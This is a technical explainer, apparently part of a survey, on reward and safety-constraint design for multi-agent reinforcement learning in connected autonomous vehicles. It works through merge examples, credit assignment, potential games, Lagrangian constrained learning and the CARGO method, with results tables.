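Both ways of combining terms produce a single number, and very different policies can have the same number. *EvaDrive* (2025) argues that a single score hides the trade-offs between goals, and it trains its planner with separate rewards for separate goals. Researchers can also compare policies on each goal separately. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and moving along it always means giving up some of one goal for more of another.

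A weighted sum picks one point on the Pareto front, and it can miss some points whatever the weights. Suppose three merging policies are scored on speed and safety. A bold policy scores 10 and 2, a cautious one 2 and 10, and a moderate one 5 and 5, so none dominates another. With equal weights that add up to 1, the bold and cautious policies each get a weighted score of 6 and the moderate one gets 5. Shifting the weights raises the score of one extreme and leaves the moderate policy at 5, so no weighted sum ever selects it. A designer who tries many weights would see the policy jump from cautious to bold and might conclude that nothing lies in between. Alternating between the two extremes would average 6 on both goals, but half of the merges would have a safety score of only 2.

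In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) trained one policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so an operator can change the trade-off without retraining. Their simulated truck drives 3 km on a three-lane motorway among cars and other trucks. The three rewards are all measured in money: revenue for arriving, minus the costs of a collision, the driver's wages and electricity. Because the method still uses weighted sums, it can find only the trade-offs that are optimal for some set of weights.

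They ran the policy with 500 sets of weights and plotted wages against electricity. With no other traffic, the Pareto front had a gap in the middle. The slowest policies ran out of time, so their wage costs were nearly the same, and only those that used the least electricity remained on the front. Adding traffic filled the gap. The best total cost, 0.0012 euros per metre, matched the theoretical optimum for a constant speed of about 24 m/s.

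The plotted front does not show the trade-off between safety and efficiency, which matters most here, because Pathare and colleagues kept only policies without a collision. A truck that crashes early saves on both wages and electricity and would look efficient, so they excluded such policies. They tested each set of weights in five episodes. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing five trips without a crash, so some points on the front may belong to unsafe policies.

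## Rewards shared between vehicles

Pathare and colleagues trained a truck policy to minimise the truck's own costs, so its reward doesn't include the delay to cars held up behind it. A reward is cooperative when it also depends on how other vehicles fare, so that a vehicle can gain by giving something up. Penalising both cars in a crash doesn't make a reward cooperative, because each car then avoids the crash for its own sake. The usual test is whether a vehicle opens a gap for another to merge, since it gets nothing in return.

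### One merge under three scores

Suppose ten CAVs are driving near a motorway junction. CAV A is on the main road and CAV B is beside it on the ramp. If A slows down to open a gap, it loses 2 points of speed reward. B can then merge at once instead of waiting at the end of the ramp, which gains it 6 points. CAV C is close by, but the merge doesn't affect it, and the other seven are far away.

| What A's score counts | Change in A's score if it opens the gap | What A learns |
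|---|---|---|
| Its own driving | −2 | Hold its speed |
| The average of all ten CAVs | (−2 + 6)/10 = +0.4 | Open the gap |
| The average of its neighbourhood (A, B and C) | (−2 + 6)/3 = +1.33 | Open the gap |

Sharing rewards does not always make A give way. If merging early were worth only 1 point to B, opening the gap would lower the total, and A would keep its speed under all three scores.

A can also learn to open gaps when its score covers only its own driving, but for a worse reason. Suppose B sometimes forces its way in, and a crash takes 50 points off A's score. Slowing down then raises A's expected score once the chance of a crash exceeds 4%. A learns to give way to vehicles that threaten to hit it, and B may learn that pushing in works.

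### Working out who deserves the credit

A receives only the team average, which combines the +0.4 in the table with the effects of everything the other nine CAVs do. If each CAV's score varies from merge to merge with a standard deviation of 5 points, the team average has a standard deviation of about 1.6, four times the benefit. The neighbourhood average has a standard deviation of 2.9, about twice the benefit in that average. Measuring the benefit equally well therefore takes 3.3 times as many merges with the team score as with the neighbourhood score, and 33 times as many in a team of 100. The difficulty of finding out whose action produced a shared result is called the credit assignment problem.

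Crashes make the problem worse. Suppose that while A opens its gap, a CAV two kilometres ahead hits something and loses 50 points. The team average falls by 5, so A scores −4.6 for a good merge, and the update makes opening gaps less likely. It takes more than twelve good merges to make up for the crash. The effect averages out over a long enough training run, because the distant crash is no more likely when A slows down than when it doesn't.

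A central critic can help. If it predicted the distant crash, its estimate includes the penalty before vehicle A acts, so the crash counts little against A. However, the critic's inputs may contain no sign of a sudden crash.

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, chose the neighbourhood score because of the credit assignment problem, and because collecting every vehicle's reward takes communication time. Theirs was an early study of multi-agent learning for ramp merges with CAVs and HDVs in both lanes. Each CAV first gets a score for its own driving, a weighted sum of four terms:

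$$r_c = -1 \text{ for a collision}, \qquad r_s = \min\left(\frac{v-10}{20},\,1\right), \qquad r_h = \ln\frac{d}{1.2\,v}, \qquad r_m = -e^{-(x-L)^2/10L}$$

Here $v$ is the speed in m/s, $d$ the gap ahead, $x$ the distance travelled along the ramp and $L$ the ramp's length. The collision term has by far the largest weight. The merging term $r_m$ penalises vehicles on the ramp more heavily as they near its end. On a 100 m ramp it is −0.08 with 50 m left, −0.67 with 20 m left and −1 at the end. The CAV's reward is the average of these scores over itself and its neighbours.

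The averaging matters because a CAV on the main road has no merging term of its own, and its headway term falls when another car merges in front of it. At 20 m/s with 48 m of free road ahead, $r_h$ is 0.69. When a 5 m car merges into the middle of that gap, 21.5 m remain and $r_h$ falls to −0.11, a loss of 0.8 per step. If the headway and merging terms have equal weights and we ignore the other terms, the merge raises the shared score only when the ramp car is within about 15 m of the end of its lane, so the reward favours late merges.

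Another weakness of the neighbourhood average is that its membership changes as vehicles move. If A scores 0.5 and a stranded ramp car scores −0.7, their average is −0.1. A can get its reward back to 0.5 by driving out of the neighbourhood instead of helping the ramp car. The average also leaves out distant effects, such as a wave of braking that reaches vehicles half a kilometre behind.

Chen and colleagues' complete system did better on safety and efficiency than several other multi-agent algorithms. They also trained on easier traffic first, blocked invalid actions and added a safety supervisor that looks several steps ahead. They credit the supervisor with a large drop in collisions. The comparison with other algorithms is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

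### When separate rewards settle

Because of these difficulties, a designer might prefer to give each CAV its own reward. Training can then fail to converge, because each vehicle keeps adapting to the others' changing policies. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, look for rewards that prevent this. They want training to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no vehicle can raise its own return by changing only its own policy.

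Their tool is the potential game (the potential here is a different idea from the one in reward shaping). In such a game there is a single function $\Phi$ with a special property: whenever one vehicle changes its policy, its own return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. Every selfish improvement is then also a step up the same hill, so learning cannot go in circles. Yan and Liu argue that a driving reward has this property if it has the form

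$$r_i = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = p_{ji}$$

The term $s_i$ depends only on the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed or acceleration. The term $p_{ij}$ concerns a pair of vehicles and must have the same value for both. A collision penalty applied equally to both cars meets this condition, but a TTC penalty applied only to the following car does not.

The function that all the vehicles increase as they learn adds up every $s_i$ and counts each pair's term once. The team total counts each pair's term twice, because both vehicles receive it, and this difference can change the outcome of a merge. Suppose A loses 2 points by slowing down, while holding its speed gives A and B a low-TTC penalty of 1.5 points each. A loses less by holding its speed, but the team loses 3 points instead of 2. Learning can therefore settle under these rewards without the vehicles becoming cooperative.

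The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the other vehicles' paths stay the same when one vehicle changes its policy. This is true of vehicles that follow fixed plans, but the policy Yan and Liu trained takes the distance and speed of its neighbours as inputs, so a change by one vehicle alters what the others do. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover their policy.

In practice they trained a single network to drive all nine vehicles in a forced merge and maximise $\Phi$ directly, which amounts to team training with each pair's penalty counted once. For comparison, they used the same reward to train a policy for the merging vehicle alone, among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. They tested both policies in 500 simulated merges.

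| Vehicles on the main road | Collisions (joint / alone) | Merging vehicle's average speed, m/s (joint / alone) | Average jerk, m/s³ (joint / alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained policy | 0 / 0 | 11.0 / 12.0 | 0.2 / 11.2 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0 / 0 | 5.7 / 9.7 | 2.3 / 9.8 |
| Constant speed, never reacting | 15.4 / 15.6 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 0.04 / 1.1 |

Collision counts are averages over five training runs. In these tests, joint training made the ride far smoother but not safer. Among rule-based drivers, the jointly trained vehicle was also 41% slower than the one trained alone, perhaps because it had trained with neighbours that made room for it. In 100 merges from the Interstate 80 recordings, however, the jointly trained policy had no collisions, while the policy trained alone averaged 3.6. The human drivers in the recordings also had no collisions and drove slightly faster,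 at 7.9 m/s against 7.1 m/s.

### The worst-off vehicle and the whole scene

An average can hide a vehicle in trouble. If nine CAVs cruise freely and one is stuck at a lane closure, the average looks good. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, give more weight to the vehicles with the lowest scores, using a soft minimum:

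$$\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the worst-off. Take three CAVs that score −0.2, −0.3 and −1.5.

| Temperature | Weight of −0.2 | Weight of −0.3 | Weight of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a low temperature the reward nearly equals the lowest vehicle score, so one vehicle's sacrifice can raise the team reward even when it lowers the average. Suppose vehicle A can give way, which lowers its score from 0 to −5 and raises vehicle B's from −6 to −2. The total falls from −6 to −7, but the minimum rises from −6 to −5, so A learns to give way.

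Sharing the reward makes credit assignment harder. Every CAV receives the same reward, and late in training one vehicle determines most of it, perhaps one on the other side of the closure. Liu and colleagues rely on a central critic that models the interactions among all the vehicles. They also lower the temperature gradually, from 2 to 0.05 over the first half of training, so that the CAVs learn ordinary driving before the hardest cases dominate.

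The full reward adds a term for the average speed of all CAVs and a bonus for getting through the bottleneck. In training runs with three random seeds, lowering the temperature during training gave the lowest collision rate. A temperature fixed at 0.05 made training erratic, and fixed values of 2 and 10 did progressively worse. Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the soft-minimum term between 0 and 1, and collisions were lowest at 0.6. They call this term the "ego" reward, but it is already shared between vehicles, so the test does not show that CAVs should give 60% of the weight to their own individual rewards.

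Liu and colleagues compared their complete system with traffic made up only of simulated human drivers on a 1.3 km route that loses a quarter of its lanes in some places and half in others. The safety-critical events in the table are gaps that are too small, low TTC, emergency braking and collisions.

| Lanes lost | Vehicles (share of CAVs) | Average speed, humans only / with CAVs | Safety-critical events, humans only / with CAVs |
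|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 25 (40%) | 16.1 / 19.0 m/s | 7.2% / 0% |
| A quarter | 40 (20%) | 15.0 / 17.2 m/s | 8.0% / 0% |
| Half | 30 (30%) | 9.3 / 14.4 m/s | 20% / 20% |
| Half | 40 (20%) | 8.4 / 12.7 m/s | 19% / 8.8% |

The speed gains are consistent, but the safety gains are less reliable where half the lanes close. This system also uses a rule-based filter to override risky lane changes and acceleration, so the zeros are not evidence for the soft minimum.

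Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SCORP*, use one reward for the whole scene. Their planner runs on a cloud server and plans the paths of up to 32 vehicles together. It first learns to imitate recorded Waymo traffic, and reinforcement learning then tunes it. For each situation, the planner samples ten joint plans. The reward covers the next four seconds and averages three terms over the controlled vehicles: collisions (weight 8), leaving the road (weight 1) and progress (weight 4). Training makes the plans that score above the average of the ten more likely.

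Comparing ten plans from the same starting point removes one source of noise, since an easy scene raises all ten scores equally. But when the ten plans score almost the same, the usual step of dividing by their standard deviation turns tiny differences into large updates. Bai and colleagues therefore discard groups with a standard deviation below 0.03 and skip the division for groups between 0.03 and 0.06. Without these rules, training collapsed after about half a million steps.

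Averaging over the scene also makes a crash count for less when more vehicles are present. Suppose 20 vehicles make half the maximum progress for 40 steps, which earns 80 points. If two of them overlap for the last ten steps, the scene loses $8 \times 2/20 \times 10 = 8$ points. A plan that prevents the crash by slowing every vehicle by more than 10% scores worse than the plan with the crash. With only two vehicles, the same crash would lose 80 points and cancel the entire reward for progress.

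Tuning cut the collision rate per evaluation from 2.04% to 1.89% and the off-road rate from 1.68% to 1.36%, and raised the average speed from 8.36 to 8.61 m/s. The drop in collisions is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated evaluations (about 0.12 points), so the off-road result is more reliable. Bai and colleagues give the example of a left turn in which the untuned planner causes a crash. After a million training steps, the planner avoids the crash but gives way too readily, and traffic slows. After ten million steps, it still avoids the crash, and the vehicles drive more decisively.

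They also tried tuning only on the 2,504 scenes in which the untuned planner had failed. The collision rate rose to 2.18%, worse than with no tuning. This resembles the erratic training that Liu and colleagues saw at a fixed low temperature. In both studies, concentrating only on the hardest cases did harm, and mixing easy and hard cases worked better.

### Counting the human drivers

All of these shared scores add up only the rewards of CAVs. If the car on the ramp is an HDV, it has no reward to share, so sharing gives A no incentive to let it in. To make CAVs help human drivers, a designer has to calculate a score for those drivers from things the CAVs can observe, such as speed or waiting time.

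A common way to set the balance comes from social psychology, where it describes how much people care about others' results. The social-value angle $\varphi$ mixes the two rewards:

$$r = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{others}}$$

At 0° the vehicle is trained only on its own reward, at 45° both rewards have equal weight, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. In the merge above, A loses 2 points and the other driver gains 6, so A opens the gap when $6\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, which holds above about 18°. At smaller angles, A would hold its speed even though slowing would help the other driver three times as much as it would hurt A.

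Peng, Keskin and colleagues (2021) used a shared reward instead of individual ones in *Connected autonomous vehicles for improving mixed traffic efficiency in unsignalized intersections*. In their simulation, two lines of vehicles, each led by one CAV with HDVs behind it, repeatedly pass through an intersection without traffic lights. The reward subtracts 1 point for every vehicle, human-driven or not, that is slower than 1.1 m/s. It also subtracts 10 points for each m/s by which the speed of one of the CAVs differs from 3 m/s.

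These weights give the two CAVs different roles. For the CAV with the target speed, a deviation of 0.1 m/s lowers the reward as much as one more queued vehicle, so it mostly keeps moving. The other CAV has no target speed and adjusts to the traffic. At first it learned to drive at full speed instead of slowing down to let the other line through. Peng and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty on the speeds of all vehicles. The second CAV then timed its approach so that the two lines crossed without blocking each other, and far fewer vehicles stopped than with one CAV or none. The study shows that two CAVs can clear a queue, but it did not test whether they do so safely, because the reward has no collision term and the evaluation covers only stopped vehicles.

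### The driver behind

A CAV's safety term can leave a human driver worse off. Suppose a CAV drives at 20 m/s, 15 m behind a car at 16 m/s, and a human driver follows 12 m behind the CAV, also at 20 m/s. The CAV's TTC to the car ahead is 3.75 seconds, just below a threshold of 4 seconds.

If the CAV brakes at 6 m/s², its TTC to the car ahead rises above 4 seconds within a tenth of a second, and the penalty ends. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it receives small penalties for two more steps, about 0.05 in total with the clipped linear shape. A TTC term for the gap ahead therefore slightly favours braking hard. But if the human driver behind takes a second to react, hard braking leaves them 9 m behind a car that is 6 m/s slower, at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds after gentle braking.

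Adding a time-to-collision (TTC) term for the gap to the vehicle behind changes the choice from the hard stop to the gentle one, because the penalty at the end of that second is then 0.625 per step for the hard stop and zero for the gentle one. A jerk term would also discourage the hard stop, but it would do so just as strongly on an empty road.

In *A Leading Cruise Controller for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Autonomy*, Wen, Jian and He tested a reward for an automated car driving between two human-driven vehicles. The reward penalises deviations from a 1.5-second headway, differences in speed and strong acceleration, both for the automated car and for the human driver behind it. The simulated follower was based on 253 recorded cases of a human following a Waymo vehicle.

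In 92 test drives, the follower's time-to-collision values were safer with the new controller than with three controllers that ignored the follower. Average speeds were almost the same, at 9.80 m/s against 9.83 m/s for the same learning method without the follower's reward. The follower's speed was only slightly smoother, with a standard deviation of 1.16 instead of 1.17 m/s. Unlike the others, the new controller also received the follower's position and speed as inputs, so the reward and the extra information both contributed.

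In an emergency, the middle car may have to choose which collision to risk. *How to Brake?* (December 2025) studies three connected vehicles in a line. The front one brakes as hard as it can, the rear one does the same 0.8 seconds later, and the learned policy controls the middle one. The severity penalty is proportional to the squared speed difference at impact and applies to a crash on either side. A risk penalty for low TTC and short distance also covers both gaps, and a collision-free stop earns a bonus. (As printed, the formula gives an opening gap a negative TTC and therefore the largest penalty, so a simulator would have to treat opening gaps separately.)

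The test covered 10,000 random situations with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. The harm measure combines the squared impact speed with the vehicles' masses.

| How the middle vehicle brakes | Situations with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| At the best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned braking, or the constant rate if that predicts less harm | 59.0% to 59.7% | 5.6 to 5.7 |

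Braking as hard as possible does badly because the middle vehicle has stronger brakes than the one behind it and starts braking 0.3 seconds sooner. The learned policy sometimes even accelerates briefly before braking, to give the vehicle behind more room.

Many of the crashes behind the 59% collision rate were unavoidable. When braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², the front vehicle stops after 33 m and the rear one, with its delay, after 49 m. If the two gaps add up to less than 16 m, there is a crash whatever the middle vehicle does. A rough calculation over the test's range of gaps and speeds suggests that a crash was unavoidable in about 55% of situations, so the learned braking was close to the best possible result.

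In a separate test, a policy from an early stage of training crashed less often than the constant rate (74.7% against 85.3%) but caused more harm (12.2 against 9.9), so ranking by crashes alone would have favored it. The results depend on the rear vehicle braking fully after a known delay, which is plausible for a CAV with a radio link. A human driver may brake later or less hard, and the middle vehicle would have to estimate that response.

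### Drivers who take advantage

Other drivers can easily exploit a CAV that values their time. Suppose A has an angle of 45° and there is a steady stream of cars on the ramp. Each driver who pushes in gains 6 points while A loses 2, so A gives way every time. Drivers who notice this have a reason to push in more often, which delays A's passengers. The CAV might never get moving at a busy junction.

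How easily other drivers can exploit a CAV depends partly on which vehicles its reward counts. If five vehicles behind A also lose 2 points each whenever it gives way, opening one gap loses 12 points in total and gains 6, so A keeps its place. A reward that counts the merging driver but not the queue behind the CAV makes exploitation easier. Peng and colleagues avoid this bias by counting every queued vehicle. Another option is to divide the cost of a risky situation according to responsibility, as *CARGO* does.

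These studies offer little evidence on whether human drivers would exploit CAVs, because their simulated drivers follow fixed models and cannot learn to take advantage of CAVs that give way. In Yan and Liu's constant-speed test, where neighbouring vehicles never make room, the merging vehicle's speed fell from 11.0 to 1.8 m/s and about 3% of its merges ended in a collision. The policy trained alone did about as badly, so the poor results come from the neighbours' behaviour and not from cooperative training.

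Liu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because one of their baselines uses rule-based CAVs with the simulator's most cooperative lane-changing setting. On the road that loses a quarter of its lanes, these CAVs reduced safety-critical events slightly, from 7.2% to 6.4%, when 20% of the human drivers were aggressive. When 40% were aggressive, events rose from 5.6% to 12.4% and the average speed fell slightly. On the road that loses half its lanes, the same CAVs cut events from 9.2% to 3.2% when 40% of the drivers were aggressive. The 12.4% figure has a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

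## Safety as a limit instead of a penalty

In the earlier ramp merge example, the CAV cut in when the TTC weight was less than four times the speed weight and waited when it was more. A designer has no obvious way to know this threshold, and it changes with the traffic. If waiting took eight seconds instead of five, the threshold would be 6.4 times the speed weight. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on risk directly, and training finds the weight.

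### A price that adjusts itself

Each time step now produces two numbers. The reward covers the task, such as speed, progress and arrival, and the cost covers safety violations, such as collisions and low TTC. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

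where $J_R$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected discounted cost and $d$ is the cost limit.

The usual way to solve this, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning, is to combine the two quantities with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

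The policy update is meant to raise $\mathcal{L}$. The multiplier update then raises $\lambda$ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

In the earlier merge example with a speed weight of 1, waiting loses 5 points of reward and cutting in has a TTC cost of 1.25. With a limit of 0.25 per merge, the CAV may cut in on one merge in five. The multiplier starts at 3 and the step size is 0.9.

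1. At a price of 3, cutting in gains 5 points and loses $3 \times 1.25 = 3.75$, so the CAV cuts in every time. The average cost is 1.25, which is 1.0 above the limit, and the multiplier rises to 3.9.
2. At 3.9, cutting in loses 4.9 points, still slightly less than it gains. The CAV keeps cutting in, and the multiplier rises to 4.8.

Cutting in now loses 6 points, so the CAV waits. The designer never had to work out that the price must be above 4.

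If training continues, the cost is zero, which is 0.25 below the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.225 per update. Four updates later it is back at 3.9 and the CAV cuts in again. The average cost over each cycle of five updates is exactly 0.25, but the final policy either always cuts in or never does, depending on when training stops. Real policies change their action probabilities gradually, which makes the swings smaller but does not remove them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the formula, in which the exact solution for the multiplier is an extreme value when the policy is fixed. The paper's graded alternative kept the average cost within budget in all six settings tested. Another remedy, which the textbook credits to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), adjusts the multiplier according to the current size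 of the violation and how fast it is changing. Hazra and colleagues still describe methods of this kind as very sensitive to their settings.

Driving studies can also use several multipliers. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains a car to cross an intersection among simulated traffic, uses one for each safety constraint. When several vehicles share one safety limit, another problem is deciding whose policy should change. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the shared cost among the vehicles when it updates their policies, but uses the undivided cost to update the multiplier.

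### What the limit leaves open

The designer still has to choose $d$. If the cost is 1 per crash and nothing else, $d$ is the allowed average number of crashes per trip. Matching the San Francisco figure of one crash per 24,800 km on 1 km trips would mean setting $d$ to 0.00004. But 10,000 simulated trips at that rate contain 0.4 crashes on average, so the multiplier would usually be updated from data with no crashes and occasionally from data with a crash rate well above the limit. The collision penalty has the same difficulty with rare events. Adding low TTC to the cost gives a steadier signal, but $d$ then limits a mixture of crashes and near misses and no longer specifies a crash rate.

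The limit also applies only to the average cost. In the merge, a CAV that cuts in at a TTC of 1.5 seconds one time in five has an average cost of 0.25, and so does a CAV that spends two seconds at a TTC of 3.5 seconds every time. Most passengers would prefer the second CAV, but both count the same under the constraint.

One response is to use a separate multiplier for each situation, high in a tight gap and zero on an empty road. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes such a method, called Feasible Actor Critic. It needs a second network to predict the multiplier, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this network makes the oscillations worse. The network can also spread a high multiplier from a dangerous situation to similar safe ones. In traffic, that could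 make a CAV avoid every truck because some trucks have cut in.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, warn that limits on expected cost can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. Early violations do no harm in a simulator, but changed conditions are more serious. A policy that met its limit among patient simulated drivers will behave the same way among impatient ones, and the multiplier, which works only during training, will not rise to correct it.

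A policy earns nothing extra for staying well below the limit, so a small error in the estimated cost can put it over. Hazra and colleagues add a small bonus that levels off quickly as the policy gets further under the limit. With one setting, being 2 units under earns about 0.86 and being 5 units under earns 0.99, so the policy keeps some distance but gains little from extreme caution. A simpler way to keep a margin is to train with a tighter limit than the real one.

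### *CARGO*: a limit for each vehicle in a ramp merge

*CARGO*, from November 2026, uses a tighter limit in cooperative merging. Its simulated main road is 520 m long, with a 100 m merging section that starts after 320 m. Half the vehicles begin on the main road and half on the ramp, at 20 to 30 m/s. Each CAV chooses five times a second whether to change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The simulator randomly varies the HDVs' acceleration and steering by 5%.

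The reward has the same four kinds of term as Chen and colleagues' reward, for collisions, speed, headway and late merging, and the team's reward is the sum over all CAVs. During training, each CAV also receives a bonus for helping. Suppose CAV A slows down, which makes CAV B three times as likely to merge as it would be on average over A's possible actions. A's influence is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If B then merges, and merging is worth 4 points more to the team than B's usual behaviour, A receives about $1.1 \times 4 = 4.4$ points, or fewer if the evidence that A affects B is weak. If B's merge harms the team, A loses points.

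The cost is separate:

$$c = w_{\text{col}}\,[\text{collision}] + w_{\text{TTC}} \sum_{q\,\in\,\{\text{front, rear}\}} \frac{w_q}{\min(\text{TTC}_q,\,T_m)}$$

Only closing gaps add to the cost. With all weights at 1, a CAV with a TTC of 2.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead and 5 seconds to the one behind has a cost of $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ for that step. Including the rear gap discourages hard braking that endangers a human driver behind. Oddly, because of the cap $T_m$, a gap closing so slowly that contact is a minute away has the same cost as one at $T_m$, while a constant gap adds no cost.

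Each CAV's expected discounted cost over an episode must stay below 75. Because the estimate of that cost may be too low, *CARGO* adds 5 to it and reserves another 5 as a margin, so the estimate must not exceed 65. How many collisions the limit allows depends on the cost weights. If a collision cost 100 and near misses cost nothing, a CAV could crash in 75% of episodes. If a collision cost 1,000, it could crash in 7.5%.

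The algorithm enforces the limits without a multiplier. After each round of training, it computes a normal update that raises the reward and keeps the update if every CAV's estimated cost is within its limit. Otherwise, it looks for the closest policy that meets the limits, and if it finds none, it keeps the old policy.

### Charging the vehicle that could have avoided the risk

When the limit is exceeded, at least one CAV has to drive more carefully, but the CAV with the highest cost may not be the cause. For example, a CAV on the main road that has to brake for a vehicle merging late has a low TTC through no fault of its own. *CARGO* therefore estimates how much risk each CAV could have avoided.

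For every CAV and every action it could have taken, a generative model produces eight possible versions of the next second, and a second network predicts their safety costs. The action's risk is the average of the two highest costs. The algorithm then builds a more careful version of the CAV's current policy by multiplying the probability of each action by $e^{-\text{risk}}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. The CAV's responsibility is the risk of its actual action minus the average risk under the more careful policy, or zero if the difference is negative.

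Suppose a CAV is equally likely to accelerate, with a risk of 3, or to brake, with a risk of 1. The careful version of this policy accelerates 12% of the time and has an average risk of 1.24. If the CAV accelerates, it is responsible for the difference, 1.76. If it brakes, it is responsible for nothing. If another driver is about to hit the CAV whatever it does, so that both actions have a risk of 3, the CAV is again responsible for nothing.

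The algorithm adds up these amounts for the CAV and the other CAVs it influences, and averages them over the episode. A CAV with more responsibility has to reduce its predicted risk by more. The required reduction cannot exceed half of what a single update could achieve, because a larger reduction might be impossible to achieve while meeting the other requirements.

HDVs appear in this calculation only as neighbours of a CAV. If a CAV brakes and the HDV behind it has to brake hard too, the low TTC between them counts. If a second HDV then runs into the first, the calculation assigns no vehicle responsibility for that collision. The estimates depend on the learned predictions, and the researchers note that errors build up as the model predicts further ahead.

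### Results at three densities

*CARGO* compares its method with seven others in light traffic (four to six vehicles), medium traffic (six to eight) and dense traffic (eight to ten). Each result covers 300 test episodes. An episode succeeds if every ramp vehicle merges and nobody collides, and the crash rate is the share of episodes with any collision. The last column gives the share of episodes with no collision in which at least one ramp vehicle failed to merge.

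| Traffic | Method | Success | Crash | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | *CARGO* | 88.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| | Chen and colleagues' method | 83.3% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| | Plain MAPPO | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Medium | *CARGO* | 50.7% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| | Chen and colleagues' method | 36.0% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| | Plain MAPPO | 48.3% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Dense | *CARGO* | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |
| | Chen and colleagues' method | 18.0% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
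| | Plain MAPPO | 12.3% | 11.0% | 76.7% |

In light traffic, *CARGO* crashed in six episodes and Chen and colleagues' method in seven, which is nearly the same. In dense traffic, *CARGO* crashed in 14 and Chen and colleagues' method in 32. The highest success rate among the other methods in dense traffic was 18.67%, from a planner that repeatedly optimises a short stretch of its own path, but that planner crashed in 45% of episodes. On each measure, *CARGO* beat whichever other method did best.

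Most dense episodes ended with no crash but with at least one vehicle still on the ramp. Plain MAPPO crashed in 11% of them and succeeded in 12.33%, so more than three quarters ended this way. A ramp vehicle that never merges avoids the riskiest part of the task, so a low crash rate can mean that few vehicles merged. Even *CARGO* left at least one vehicle unmerged in almost two thirds of its dense episodes, with at most ten vehicles on the road.

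To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained versions without it. The results for dense traffic are:

| Version | Success | Crash | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |
| Same correction for every CAV | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |
| No cost limit and no responsibility | 11.0% | 14.3% | 17.4 m/s |
| No bonus for helping | 2.3% | 19.3% | 20.5 m/s |

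The limit more than halved the crash rate even when every CAV received the same correction, but traffic slowed badly. Correcting only the responsible CAVs restored the speed. In light traffic, the uniform correction lowered crashes only from 7.7% to 7.0% while cutting success from 86% to 59%. The reward's bonus for helping mattered at least as much as the limit. Without the bonus, the system still crashed in 19% of dense episodes despite the limit.

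The researchers also tried enforcing the limit with Lagrange multipliers instead of their own method, keeping everything else the same. In light traffic, this version crashed in 22.7% of episodes and succeeded in 30.3%, while the version with no limit crashed in 7.7% and succeeded in 86%. Because adding a safety constraint nearly tripled the crash rate, training probably went wrong, which fits the sensitivity to settings that Hazra and colleagues describe. The result is weak evidence against multipliers in general, because it comes from one set-up at one traffic density, and a carefully tuned multiplier might do better.

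### Minimum TTC as a yardstick

The same tests can show how well TTC measures track actual crashes. Minimum TTC here is the lowest TTC in each episode, averaged over episodes.

| Traffic | Method | Minimum TTC | Steps with TTC below the threshold | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | SCIC | 0.50 s | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Medium | MAACKTR | 0.75 s | 12.2% | 56.7% |
| Dense | SCIC | 1.14 s | 6.6% | 39.3% |
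| Dense | Chen and colleagues' method | 1.15 s | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| Dense | Causality Aware | 1.16 s | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| Light | Chen and colleagues' method | 2.90 s | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Light | Causality Aware | 3.33 s | 0.6% | 15.7% |

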